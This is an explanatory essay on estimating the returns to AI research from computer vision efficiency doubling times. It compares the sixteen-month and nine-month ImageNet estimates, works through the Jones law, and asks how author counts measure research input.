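# Estimating the returns to AI research from computer vision efficiency doubling times

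## The returns parameter and how two growth rates yield it

The returns to research effort, a concept from the economics of innovation, measure how much progress additional research produces. AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves, and whether this leads to a lasting acceleration or a temporary speed-up depends heavily on how large the returns are. One of the main sources of evidence is image classification, in which a computer identifies what is in a photograph. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a classifier to a given accuracy halved every nine to sixteen months, depending on the estimate, while research effort in the field also grew fast. Dividing the growth rate of training efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives the returns parameter, r, which many forecasts of AI-driven progress rely on.

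The returns parameter, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles as a result of the number of researchers in a field doubling and staying doubled. If r is two, efficiency ends up four times as high as it would otherwise have been. If r is one half, it ends up about 41% higher, since two such increases make one doubling. New researchers need time to make a difference, so r describes where efficiency settles in the long run, relative to the path it would have followed without them.

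### Efficiency, effort and ImageNet

Training efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. In its example from language models, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. The measure excludes gains from buying more computers, so a laboratory that spends ten times as much on training may get a better model without changing A.

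The usual benchmark for images is ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. In the standard test, a program learns from about 1.2 million pictures sorted into 1,000 categories, and researchers then measure how often it picks the right category for pictures it has not seen. The test has stayed the same for years, so researchers can pick an accuracy and compare how much computation a classifier needed to reach it in different years, such as 2012 and 2015.

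Research input, written I, is harder to measure because no single quantity captures effort. Analysts count papers or authors, add up spending adjusted for rising wages and prices, or combine labour with the computation used in experiments. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) counted the distinct authors who had published on deep learning for computer vision. The choice of measure greatly affects the resulting estimate, but the algebra that follows is the same for all of them.

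### The Jones law of motion

The equation behind r comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. In the form that Erdil and colleagues use, it reads:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, or how fast A changes as a fraction of A. On the right, θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace and absorbs the choice of units.

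λ (lambda) is the exponent on research input, and it governs how much faster progress goes when more people work at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.5 they make it only 41% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

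β (beta) is the exponent on past progress, and it governs how quickly further improvements get harder to find. With β = 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a team of constant size can sustain. Ord's name for this one is fishing out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, offers some examples of fish already caught: AI developers have learned to strip duplicated text out of their training data and to strike the right balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make either discovery a second time.

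Older theories of growth are special cases of this model. If λ and β are both zero, efficiency grows at the rate θ regardless of research effort. If β is zero and λ is one, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model, a constant research force produces steady exponential growth. If β is positive, growth slows under a constant research force, and the research force must keep growing to hold the growth rate steady.

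The returns parameter is the ratio of the exponents, r = λ/β. To see that this ratio answers the question about doubling researchers, solve the law for A. Collecting the A terms on one side and adding up over time gives

A^β = A₀^β + βθ∫I^λ dt

where A₀ is efficiency at the start. Now imagine two fields alike in every respect, except that one has twice as many researchers at every date. Its integral is 2^λ times as large. Once both fields have left their starting point far behind, A₀ hardly counts, so A^β is 2^λ times as large too, and A itself is 2^(λ/β) times as large. That is λ/β extra doublings. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 has r = 2, while one with λ = 0.5 and β = 1 has r = 0.5.

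Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the power of A in the equation for dA/dt once AI does the research. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ otherwise.

### From the law to a ratio

Nobody can observe λ or β directly. Under steady growth nobody needs to, at least to find r. Suppose that efficiency grows at a constant rate g_A and research input at a constant rate g_I. Take logarithms of both sides of the law:

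ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

Then differentiate with respect to time. The left side is constant, so its derivative is zero. The derivative of ln A is g_A and that of ln I is g_I. This leaves

λg_I = βg_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The ratio estimate of the returns parameter is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Much of its popularity comes from needing only these two numbers.

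The assumption of steady growth does real work here. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same ratio while keeping the term that steady growth removes. In the notation used here, their equation is

d(ln g_A)/dt = λg_I − βg_A

If efficiency is growing more slowly than r times the growth rate of input, the right side is positive and progress speeds up; if it is growing faster, progress slows down. Either way, the growth rate of efficiency moves towards rg_I, where the ratio estimate is correct. Near that point, the remaining gap closes at a rate of λg_I a year, so if λ is small or research input is growing slowly, the growth rate can stay away from rg_I for a decade or more, and the ratio can be far from r during that time.

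Two steady growth trends determine r but not the individual values of λ and β, because every pair of exponents with the same ratio fits the trends equally well. For example, λ = 1 with β = 0.5 fits as well as λ = 0.2 with β = 0.1.

The practice of comparing research effort with the progress it yields owes most to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, they compiled evidence from industries, products and firms, and found that nearly everywhere research effort was rising steeply and progress per researcher was falling. Maintaining the regular doubling of chip density, for instance, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated β at about 3.1, assuming λ is 1, which makes r about 0.32. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise productivity by about 25%.

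Their method was a little more elaborate than dividing two growth rates, but division gives a similar answer. Erdil and colleagues point out that US productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research input by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Research input here is investment in intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full law to the same data, they got about 0.25, close to that ratio, but they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The figure of 0.32 depends on believing, on other grounds, that research drives productivity. Most economists believe this, but these data provide little support for it.

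### Doubling times

Studies of AI usually report doubling times instead of growth rates. A quantity that doubles every T years grows at a continuous rate of ln 2/T, or 0.693/T. Efficiency that doubles every nine months (0.75 years) grows at 0.924 a year, and efficiency that doubles every sixteen months (1.33 years) grows at 0.520 a year.

Because ln 2 appears in both growth rates, it cancels when one divides them:

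r = (ln 2/T_A)/(ln 2/T_I) = T_I/T_A

The returns parameter, r, is the doubling time of research input divided by the doubling time of efficiency. If research input doubled every 12 months and efficiency doubled every 9 months, r would be 12/9, or 1.33. If efficiency instead doubled every 16 months, r would be 12/16, or 0.75.

An easy mistake here is using ordinary annual percentages instead of continuous growth rates. Efficiency that doubles every nine months rises by 152% over a year, and input that doubles every twelve months rises by 100%. Dividing those percentages gives 1.52, well above the correct 1.33. The error would be tiny for the US economy, where both rates are a few percent, but it is large at the growth rates typical of AI.

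### Why the value 1 matters

For most technologies nothing special happens at r = 1. It becomes a dividing line when the technology does its own research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the standard argument. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c, and let A be the amount of research work that a given amount of computation performs. Research input is then I = cA: if efficiency doubles, the same machines do the work of twice as many researchers. Put this into the Jones law and it becomes

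(1/A)(dA/dt) = θc^λA^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends only on A. Each doubling of efficiency doubles research input, which produces r further doublings of efficiency. As A rises, the growth rate therefore rises if r is greater than 1 (λ > β), stays constant if r equals 1, giving exponential growth, and falls if r is less than 1, although efficiency never stops rising.

How fast it gathers speed is another matter, and depends on the difference λ − β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and so changes the time that the next doubling takes:

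| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 93% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 141% |

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would take only 3.4 times as long as the first. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, they would take about 15 times as long as the first, even though r is still 2. An estimate of the ratio r therefore can't distinguish these cases. It is evidence about whether progress would accelerate, but not about how fast.

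Infinite efficiency in finite time is an artefact of the equation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen, and thinks such models may describe growth only until it meets some limit. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits.

The threshold also rests on assumptions that one could reasonably reject, most obviously full automation. Tadepalli models research as a range of tasks, only some of which AI can do, and finds that efficiency returns above 1 are then not enough for acceleration, because the share of tasks left to humans must also shrink fast enough to keep those tasks from limiting overall progress. The assumption of a fixed stock of computers is conservative, since more computers would mean more automated researchers and make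 acceleration easier.

A more troubling assumption is that research requires only thinking, when AI researchers also need computers to run experiments. Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if better software does little to reduce the computation that experiments need. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the extreme case, where labour and computation are strong complements and neither can readily replace the other. A fixed stock of computers then limits effective research input, however many automated researchers there are. Growth accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises, and in that case even a constant team of humans would produce an explosion. Under strong complementarity, r > 1 therefore doesn't show that growth would accelerate.

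The step I = cA holds almost by definition when A measures how cheaply a trained system runs, because halving the running cost allows twice as many copies. But the vision data measure the cost of training. Cheaper training gives a better model for the same money, and it is unclear how many additional researchers a better model is worth. Chan and colleagues get the same threshold for training efficiency by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to it, an assumption they call potentially questionable. They also note that economists have tested models of this kind mostly on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

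The threshold of 1 for r is specific to the feedback loop in automated AI research. Erdil and colleagues describe an economy that reinvests its output in capital, which in turn drives research. Growth there becomes explosive once r plus the exponent on capital in production exceeds 1, so a smaller r is enough. Comparing the US economy's r of 0.32 with the threshold for automated AI research therefore doesn't show that it is too low for explosive growth.

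### Why forecasters turned to vision

Estimating r for AI requires a trend in efficiency, and few exist because someone has to establish how much computation it took to reach the same performance in different years. This is laborious and sometimes impossible. When Erdil and colleagues looked for usable records, they found rich data for a single chess engine, Stockfish, and long-run averages for four other areas of software. Two of those, linear programming and the solving of logical satisfiability problems, are older branches of computing with little resemblance to modern AI. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, the record covered only 2015 to 2019 and measured savings in experience, not in computation. The computer vision record covered a decade of deep learning, from 2012 to 2022, and showed efficiency doubling every nine months. It measured savings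 in computation, which AI developers have to pay for.

Dividing the growth rate of computer vision efficiency by the growth rate of the number of authors gives an estimate of 1.45 for the returns parameter, which implies that the number of authors was doubling roughly every thirteen months. The estimate is above 1, the threshold for explosive growth, and far above the 0.32 for the US economy. The evidence for it is thin, however. As Epoch AI concedes, the output side of the calculation consists of one average growth rate, so nobody can check whether efficiency responded to effort as the Jones law requires.

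Efficiency estimates now exist for language models too. Cunningham and colleagues use one in which efficiency triples every year, compare it with research effort that also triples every year, and get a returns parameter, r, of about 1. But according to Tadepalli, estimates of the efficiency growth rate for language models, the numerator of r, vary by an order of magnitude across sources. The competing estimates of the efficiency doubling time for computer vision, nine months and sixteen months, differ by only a factor of 1.8. But r is inversely proportional to the doubling time, so switching from one estimate to the other changes r by the same factor.

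## What the nine-month and sixteen-month doubling times measure

Both doubling times for vision are based on ImageNet classifiers from 2012 onwards, but the methods differ. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known classifiers at OpenAI and counted the operations each one needed to reach a fixed accuracy. They found a doubling time of sixteen months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted an equation to other researchers' published results, without training any models themselves, and found a doubling time of nine months.

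### Retraining models to AlexNet's accuracy

AlexNet, a neural network introduced by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in 2012, set off the modern wave of interest in deep learning. Hernandez and Brown trained a copy that reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, meaning that the correct category was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%. Hernandez and Brown then trained later designs from scratch and recorded how much computation each used to reach 79.1%.

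For most of these designs they used the example code that comes with PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and kept its suggested settings with few changes. The compute for a training run is the number of operations per picture, times the number of pictures in the training set, times the number of passes through the set. Every model trained on the same 1.28 million pictures, so comparisons depend only on operations per picture and passes. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per picture, and EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Total operations for each picture in the training set therefore fell from 69.3 billion to 1.56 billion, a 44-fold reduction.

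The trend line follows the record-holders. Hernandez and Brown plotted 16 models by date and cost, and at each date kept the lowest cost so far. Only six models ever held the record:

| Model | Year | Passes needed | Billion operations per picture | Efficiency relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
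| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

Some famous designs are missing from the line. ResNet-50, from 2015, needed less than half as much computation as AlexNet, but GoogLeNet had already needed even less. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more than AlexNet, although it becomes more accurate than AlexNet with further training.

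A 44-fold gain is about 5.5 doublings. Over seven years, that is one doubling about every 15 months, while Hernandez and Brown report 16. With so few data points, the estimate depends heavily on how they are dated. Elsewhere in the paper, Hernandez and Brown put the interval between AlexNet and EfficientNet at six years, which would give a doubling time of 13 months.

The doubling time also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the remaining 28 added 0.3 percentage points. If training had stopped at 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold efficiency gain over the same seven years, or a doubling about every 17 months.

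The learning rate schedule had a larger effect on the models in between. The learning rate sets how strongly each training step adjusts a network, and in the usual recipe it drops tenfold every 30 passes. At first, many models hit the target at pass 31, right after the drop. Hernandez and Brown therefore switched to a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Each factor of two is one doubling out of 5.5. EfficientNet's creators supplied its figure, so the end of the line depends less on this choice. Without EfficientNet, the line would end at ShuffleNet v2, whose 25-fold gain in six years still gives a doubling every 15.5 months, though that figure depends on the smooth decline.

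Hernandez and Brown think their method understates progress. Researchers had tuned the later models for final accuracy, not for reaching 79.1% quickly. More importantly, the method measures progress only after someone has reached the target. AlexNet itself was a large advance over earlier systems, which might have needed an enormous amount of computation to match it, and the 44-fold figure includes none of that advance. On the other hand, the method counts only the final training run, so it leaves out the computation used in the automated search through many possible designs that produced EfficientNet.

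### Other accuracies and other tasks

Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, to see how much the choice of target mattered. EfficientNet reached it about four years later with a tenth of the computation, and they estimated a doubling time of 17 months. They call this a shallow check because it compares only two models, but the result surprised them, since they had worried that a harder target would give a very different rate.

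They also measured the compute needed to run a trained classifier, which determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of computers can support. At AlexNet's accuracy, this fell 18-fold in five years, so efficiency doubled every 15 months. At ResNet-50's accuracy, it fell tenfold in three and a half years, so efficiency doubled every 13 months. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that the doubling times for training vision models may be roughly right for running them too.

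Efficiency improved much faster on other tasks. In translation from English to French, a 2017 network matched the quality of one from three years earlier with 61 times less computation, a doubling about every six months. In Go, the computation needed fell eightfold in about a year. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing Go with vision, because the Go programs came from one research group and covered a short period. The translation figure is harder to dismiss, because translation is the only other task with a multi-year record. Its efficiency improved more than twice as fast as the sixteen-month rate, which was measured on a single vision task.

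### Fitting an equation to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted to use published results without retraining any models. Their sample, which builds on a dataset by Neil Thompson and colleagues, has 124 ImageNet models from the decade after AlexNet. Most papers don't report how much computation training took, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the network's design and the number of passes, or from the hardware and the training time. When they used hardware and training time, they often assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. They took at most three models from any paper and left out retrained copies of older models and models that involve automated design search. The rule against design search appears to exclude EfficientNet, the end point of the sixteen-month line.

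Apart from random error, their equation is

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

where P is top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which a model's first guess is right. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C stands for effective computation and D for effective data:

C = a₀ + a₁(year − 2012) + a₂ ln(computation)

D = b₀ + b₁(year − 2012) + b₂ ln(number of pictures)

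Computation and pictures are measured in multiples of what AlexNet used, so for AlexNet both logarithms are zero. The fitted values a₀ = 0.889 and b₀ = 1.783 give σ(C) = 0.71 and σ(D) = 0.86, so AlexNet's predicted accuracy is 61%, compared with an actual accuracy of about 63%. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of either computation or data limits accuracy. In 2012, unlimited computation could have raised accuracy to at most 86% on the same pictures.

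Compute-augmenting progress, such as a design that needs fewer operations to learn the same thing, has the same effect as more computation and appears in a₁. Data-augmenting progress, such as a design that learns as much from fewer pictures, has the same effect as more pictures and appears in b₁. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated b₁ at 0.019, too small to distinguish from zero, and concluded that most algorithmic progress in vision was compute-augmenting. Their summary of the work, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), attributes roughly 45% of the improvement in accuracy to more computation, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

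The nine-month figure comes from the ratio of a₁ to a₂. Doubling computation adds a₂ ln 2 to C, which is 0.107 when a₂ = 0.154. A year of better algorithms adds a₁ = 0.159, as much as one and a half doublings of computation, so better algorithms match one doubling about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu's headline figure of 8.95 months is an average over many resampled versions of the dataset, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

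The interval is so wide because quite different coefficients fit the data almost equally well. In some resampled datasets, the best fit moved to a very different set of values. Erdil and Besiroglu added prior assumptions that pull the coefficients towards zero, because without them about 5% of resampled datasets gave unrealistic results for data. The endpoints of the interval are also inexact, since the paper also reports the ratio as a growth rate of 1.01 a year with an interval of 0.25 to 2.15, which would correspond to doubling times between 4 and 34 months.

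The equation also assumes that efficiency grew at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because most of their models come from the later years, leaving too few early ones to estimate a separate rate for each year. They caution that the data can't show whether the rate was constant. The ratio estimate of r requires a constant rate, so here it depends on an untested assumption.

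### Why the figures differ

| | Hernandez and Brown | Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012 to 2019 | 2012 to 2022 |
| Target | 79.1% top-5 accuracy | No single accuracy |
| Sample | 16 retrained models, 6 of them record-holders | 124 published models |
| Held fixed | Accuracy and training pictures | Computation and number of pictures, through the equation |
| Training computation | Counted | Estimated from papers |
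| Doubling time | 16 months | 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25) |

Sixteen months lies well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu describe the results as consistent. The agreement is weak, since almost any plausible rate would fit. The longest doubling time in the interval is seven times the shortest, and r would vary by the same factor.

Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that the choice of accuracy target explains part of the difference, if the difference is real. An easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because people can reach it with an old design and a bit more computation. An old design may never reach a very hard target, so nearly the whole gain counts as algorithmic. For example, VGG-11 is less efficient than AlexNet at reaching AlexNet's accuracy, but it counts as an infinite improvement at any accuracy that AlexNet can't reach. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate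 that the halving time could vary about tenfold, from 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%.

There are two reasons to doubt that this accounts for much of the gap. First, nearly all of the tenfold variation comes from the highest accuracy target. At 60%, close to AlexNet's level, the calculated halving time is still less than half what Hernandez and Brown measured there. Second, the pattern seems to come from the equation. The fitted coefficients for 2012 give halving times of 7.6 months at 60% and 7.4 months at 70%, very close to the published values, and the halving time shrinks towards zero as the target approaches the ceiling set by the data. The retrained models showed no such pattern, though it would be easy to miss with only two targets.

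Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that their method picks up improvements in the software that runs neural networks on graphics chips, while Hernandez and Brown's retrained models all used the same modern software. This could explain some of the difference in doubling times, but only for models whose computation Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from training time, because faster software doesn't change the number of operations in a run. Hernandez and Brown deliberately left out these gains to isolate progress in algorithms.

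Selection bias is a more serious worry about the nine-month figure. Apart from random error, the equation assumes everyone in a given year has equally good algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, applied the same approach to text and found that the computation needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also train on more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates progress. The estimate is too high if developers use less data because their methods are better.

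The error could be large. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation. A comparison with controlled experiments suggests that the language estimate might be about nine times too high, though Whitfill describes this as very much a first pass. The objection applies to nearly all estimates from published results, including the nine-month figure, though the direction of any error there is unclear. It largely doesn't apply to the sixteen-month figure, because Hernandez and Brown ran the training themselves.

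Fixed targets sometimes give the faster estimate. For language models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew lines through the most efficient models at given levels of capability, and found that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Efficiency therefore doubled every two to three months, compared with nearly eight months in Ho and colleagues' fitted model. The two estimates cover different periods, and the faster one includes improvements made after the main training run. But lines through a handful of models can also be very misleading. A 2026 review by Epoch AI describes two models with similar performance, released about a month apart, one of which used a fifth as much computation as the other. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, every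 year.

### One number for many scales

These doubling times are based on the assumption that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives a hypothetical example in which an innovation halves the computation needed to train a tiny network but cuts it tenfold for an enormous one. The gain would then depend on the size of the network, and a single figure would be an average over the sizes people happened to train.

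Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained LSTMs, an older network design, and transformers, the design behind modern chatbots, at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most other innovations they tested gave small savings that stayed about the same at every size and together came to less than tenfold.

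They extrapolated to runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose value grows with the size of the run: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. This is a long extrapolation because, as Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations.

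If this is right, measured efficiency can rise without any new discoveries. Suppose developers keep using the same modern transformer but train larger and larger versions. Their efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, which falls further behind as the runs grow, but wouldn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Larger computing budgets would have produced all of the growth measured against the LSTM, so dividing that growth by the growth in researchers would overstate r.

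Efficiency gains that depend on scale affect the two vision estimates differently. Hernandez and Brown held accuracy fixed, so their training runs shrank over time, and EfficientNet needed 1/44 of AlexNet's computation. Growing budgets therefore can't have made their sixteen-month doubling time too short, but it misses any gains that appear only in large runs. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation gives computation the same effect, a₂, in every year. If newer designs make better use of large budgets, and budgets grew over the decade, some gains from scale can be counted as progress over time. The nine-month doubling time may therefore partly reflect growth in computation.

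Vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, are an example of scale dependence in vision. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) trained some from scratch alongside ResNets, and the vision transformers had notably lower top-1 accuracy than the ResNets. The paper cites advice to train vision transformers on 14 million to 300 million images, at least ten times as many as in ImageNet's standard training set. A test confined to that set could therefore make a vision transformer look worse than an older design that it beats when data are plentiful.

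Settling whether efficiency gains depend on scale would require models of the same generation at very different sizes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates efficiency gains across many language benchmarks, also assumes that they don't. It leaves testing this assumption to future work because it lacked suitable models.

### Better data or better algorithms

Some of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that recent language models owe far more to better training data than to new methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe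 cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the period, which is about a third of the product of the separate gains.

Patel and Han's experiment was small, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large runs possible, which a comparison at fixed size can't show. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) distinguishes data improvements that raise the best performance a model can reach from those that only help it reach the same performance sooner. The advantage of the second kind tends to fade as training continues, so the measured saving depends on when the run is stopped.

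Better data can't explain the sixteen-month figure, because Hernandez and Brown trained every model on the same images. It could explain some of the nine-month figure. Erdil and Besiroglu's sample includes models trained on larger datasets, and their equation includes the number of images but not their quality. If later datasets were better, the improvement would look like algorithmic progress. This matters for r because people who collect and clean images also raise efficiency, but a count of authors on deep learning papers may leave many of them out.

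No newer measurement of the vision trend seems to have replaced these two. In 2020 OpenAI opened a public repository, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, to collect new efficiency records in image recognition and translation. But Gundlach and colleagues still quote the 44-fold gain for vision, and Tadepalli still cited Erdil and Besiroglu in October 2026. In Tadepalli's simulations of automated AI research, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth accelerates, more than all other inputs combined.

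## Measuring research input by papers and authors

Erdil and colleagues estimated a returns parameter of 1.45 for computer vision by comparing the nine-month efficiency doubling time with the growth rate of research effort. They measured research effort by counting the distinct authors on papers that OpenAlex, a free online catalogue of scholarly publications, labels as both "computer vision" and "deep learning". For the other software fields they studied, they used a single label.

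### What the author count implies

The paper gives neither the author counts nor their growth rate, but multiplying r by the efficiency doubling time recovers the doubling time of authors. For vision that is 1.45 × 9 = 13 months, or a growth rate of 0.64 a year. The same calculation works for the other fields:

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubling time | Ratio estimate of r | Implied doubling time of authors |
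|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012 to 2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 13 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015 to 2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 18 months |
| Logical satisfiability | 1997 to 2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 8.3 years |
| Linear programming | 1998 to 2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 9.5 years |

Vision has by far the fastest-growing input. At that rate, the number of authors would grow almost 590-fold from 2012 to 2022. The effort to make image classifiers more efficient is unlikely to have grown that much.

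According to OpenAlex, a machine-learning model scores how well each label fits a paper and assigns those that score at least 0.3. The labels form a hierarchy, and a paper also receives every broader label above the ones assigned, even if the broader label scored close to zero. The count can therefore include papers only loosely related to computer vision. OpenAlex's *Concepts (deprecated)* now lists these labels as retired, but users can still retrieve every paper with a given label.

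### Counting papers instead

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), used the same two labels for vision but counted papers, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. An author count gives the same weight to someone who wrote ten papers and a student who helped with one. Their central estimate of r for vision was above 1 but below their estimate for language models, and the 90% intervals were wide and overlapped a good deal.

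Earlier work has been described as counting papers, although Erdil and colleagues counted authors. The difference matters if teams grow or researchers publish more often. Suppose the average paper had three authors in 2012 and five in 2022, while each author kept publishing at the same pace. The number of authors would then grow faster than the number of papers by 0.05 a year, and an r of 1.45 based on authors would become 1.58 based on papers. If instead each author published more every year and teams stayed the same size, the number of papers would grow faster than the number of authors, and r would be lower when based on papers.

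Papers are an awkward measure of research input because they are a product of research. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) treats them as an output of AI research, alongside patents and benchmark scores, and measures labour by the number of people employed in relevant occupations. If researchers start splitting the same work into more papers, the paper count rises without extra effort, and the estimate of r is too low. Counts of papers and authors also leave out work that companies don't publish. If a growing share of vision research went unpublished, effort grew faster than either count, and the estimate of r is too high.

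### Which errors matter

Only growth rates enter the calculation, so a count can be badly wrong in level and still give the right r. If two thirds of the labelled authors had nothing to do with image classifiers in 2012, and two thirds still had nothing to do with them in 2022, the error cancels. What matters is whether the ratio of the count to true effort changes. Write M for the count and s for that ratio, so that M = sI. The growth rates then add, g_M = g_s + g_I, and the true returns parameter is

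r = g_A/(g_M − g_s)

If the author count grew faster than true effort by 0.1 a year, the true r is 1.72 instead of 1.45. If it grew more slowly by the same amount, the true r is 1.25. For r to be 1 at the nine-month doubling time, effort must have grown faster than the count by 0.29 a year, which compounds to a nearly 18-fold difference over the decade.

Ideally, Erdil and colleagues would choose the input measure that makes the Jones law fit the efficiency data best. At a minimum, they would want the data to rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. They found that many measures fail this test even in fields with plentiful data. Nobody can run the test for vision, because the only efficiency figure there is a single average growth rate. Their results are sensitive to the choice of input measure, and they acknowledge that they had no principled way to choose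 one.

### Narrow and broad definitions of the field

Erdil and colleagues use computer chess to illustrate the problem of deciding whom to count. One could count the people who work on the best chess engines, or everyone in the world who researches game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. Few vision researchers used deep learning before AlexNet in 2012. Much of the later growth in the number who did must have come from people who already worked on vision and switched methods.

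Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of vision researchers used deep learning in 2012 and 90% did in 2022. That switch alone would multiply the number of deep-learning authors by 90, so the whole field would need to grow only 6.5-fold to produce the 590-fold increase. If we count only deep-learning authors, research input grows at 0.64 a year and r is 1.45. If we count all vision researchers, it would grow at 0.19 a year and r would be 4.9.

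The choice between the narrow and broad counts depends on whether a vision researcher who took up neural networks in 2014 was a new source of effort. The case for the narrow count is that efficiency here means the efficiency of programs trained on ImageNet, and someone designing image features by hand in 2012 was doing little to improve neural networks. The broad count may be better because researchers who switched brought their knowledge with them, including what they had learned over years about what makes images hard to classify. The narrow count leaves out their earlier work. If that work contributed, true input grew more slowly than the narrow count, and 1.45 is too low.

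Broader measures of AI research grow much more slowly. Douglas and Verstyuk find that the numbers of AI papers and patents each doubled about every ten years over several decades. Dividing ten years by nine months would give an r of 13, but that comparison is unfair because most of the ten-year trend predates deep learning. The patent trend since 2012 is a closer match in time, with a doubling every two and a half to three years, which would give an r between 3.3 and 4. However, these patents cover all of AI, and companies may file more of them for legal or commercial reasons without doing more research.

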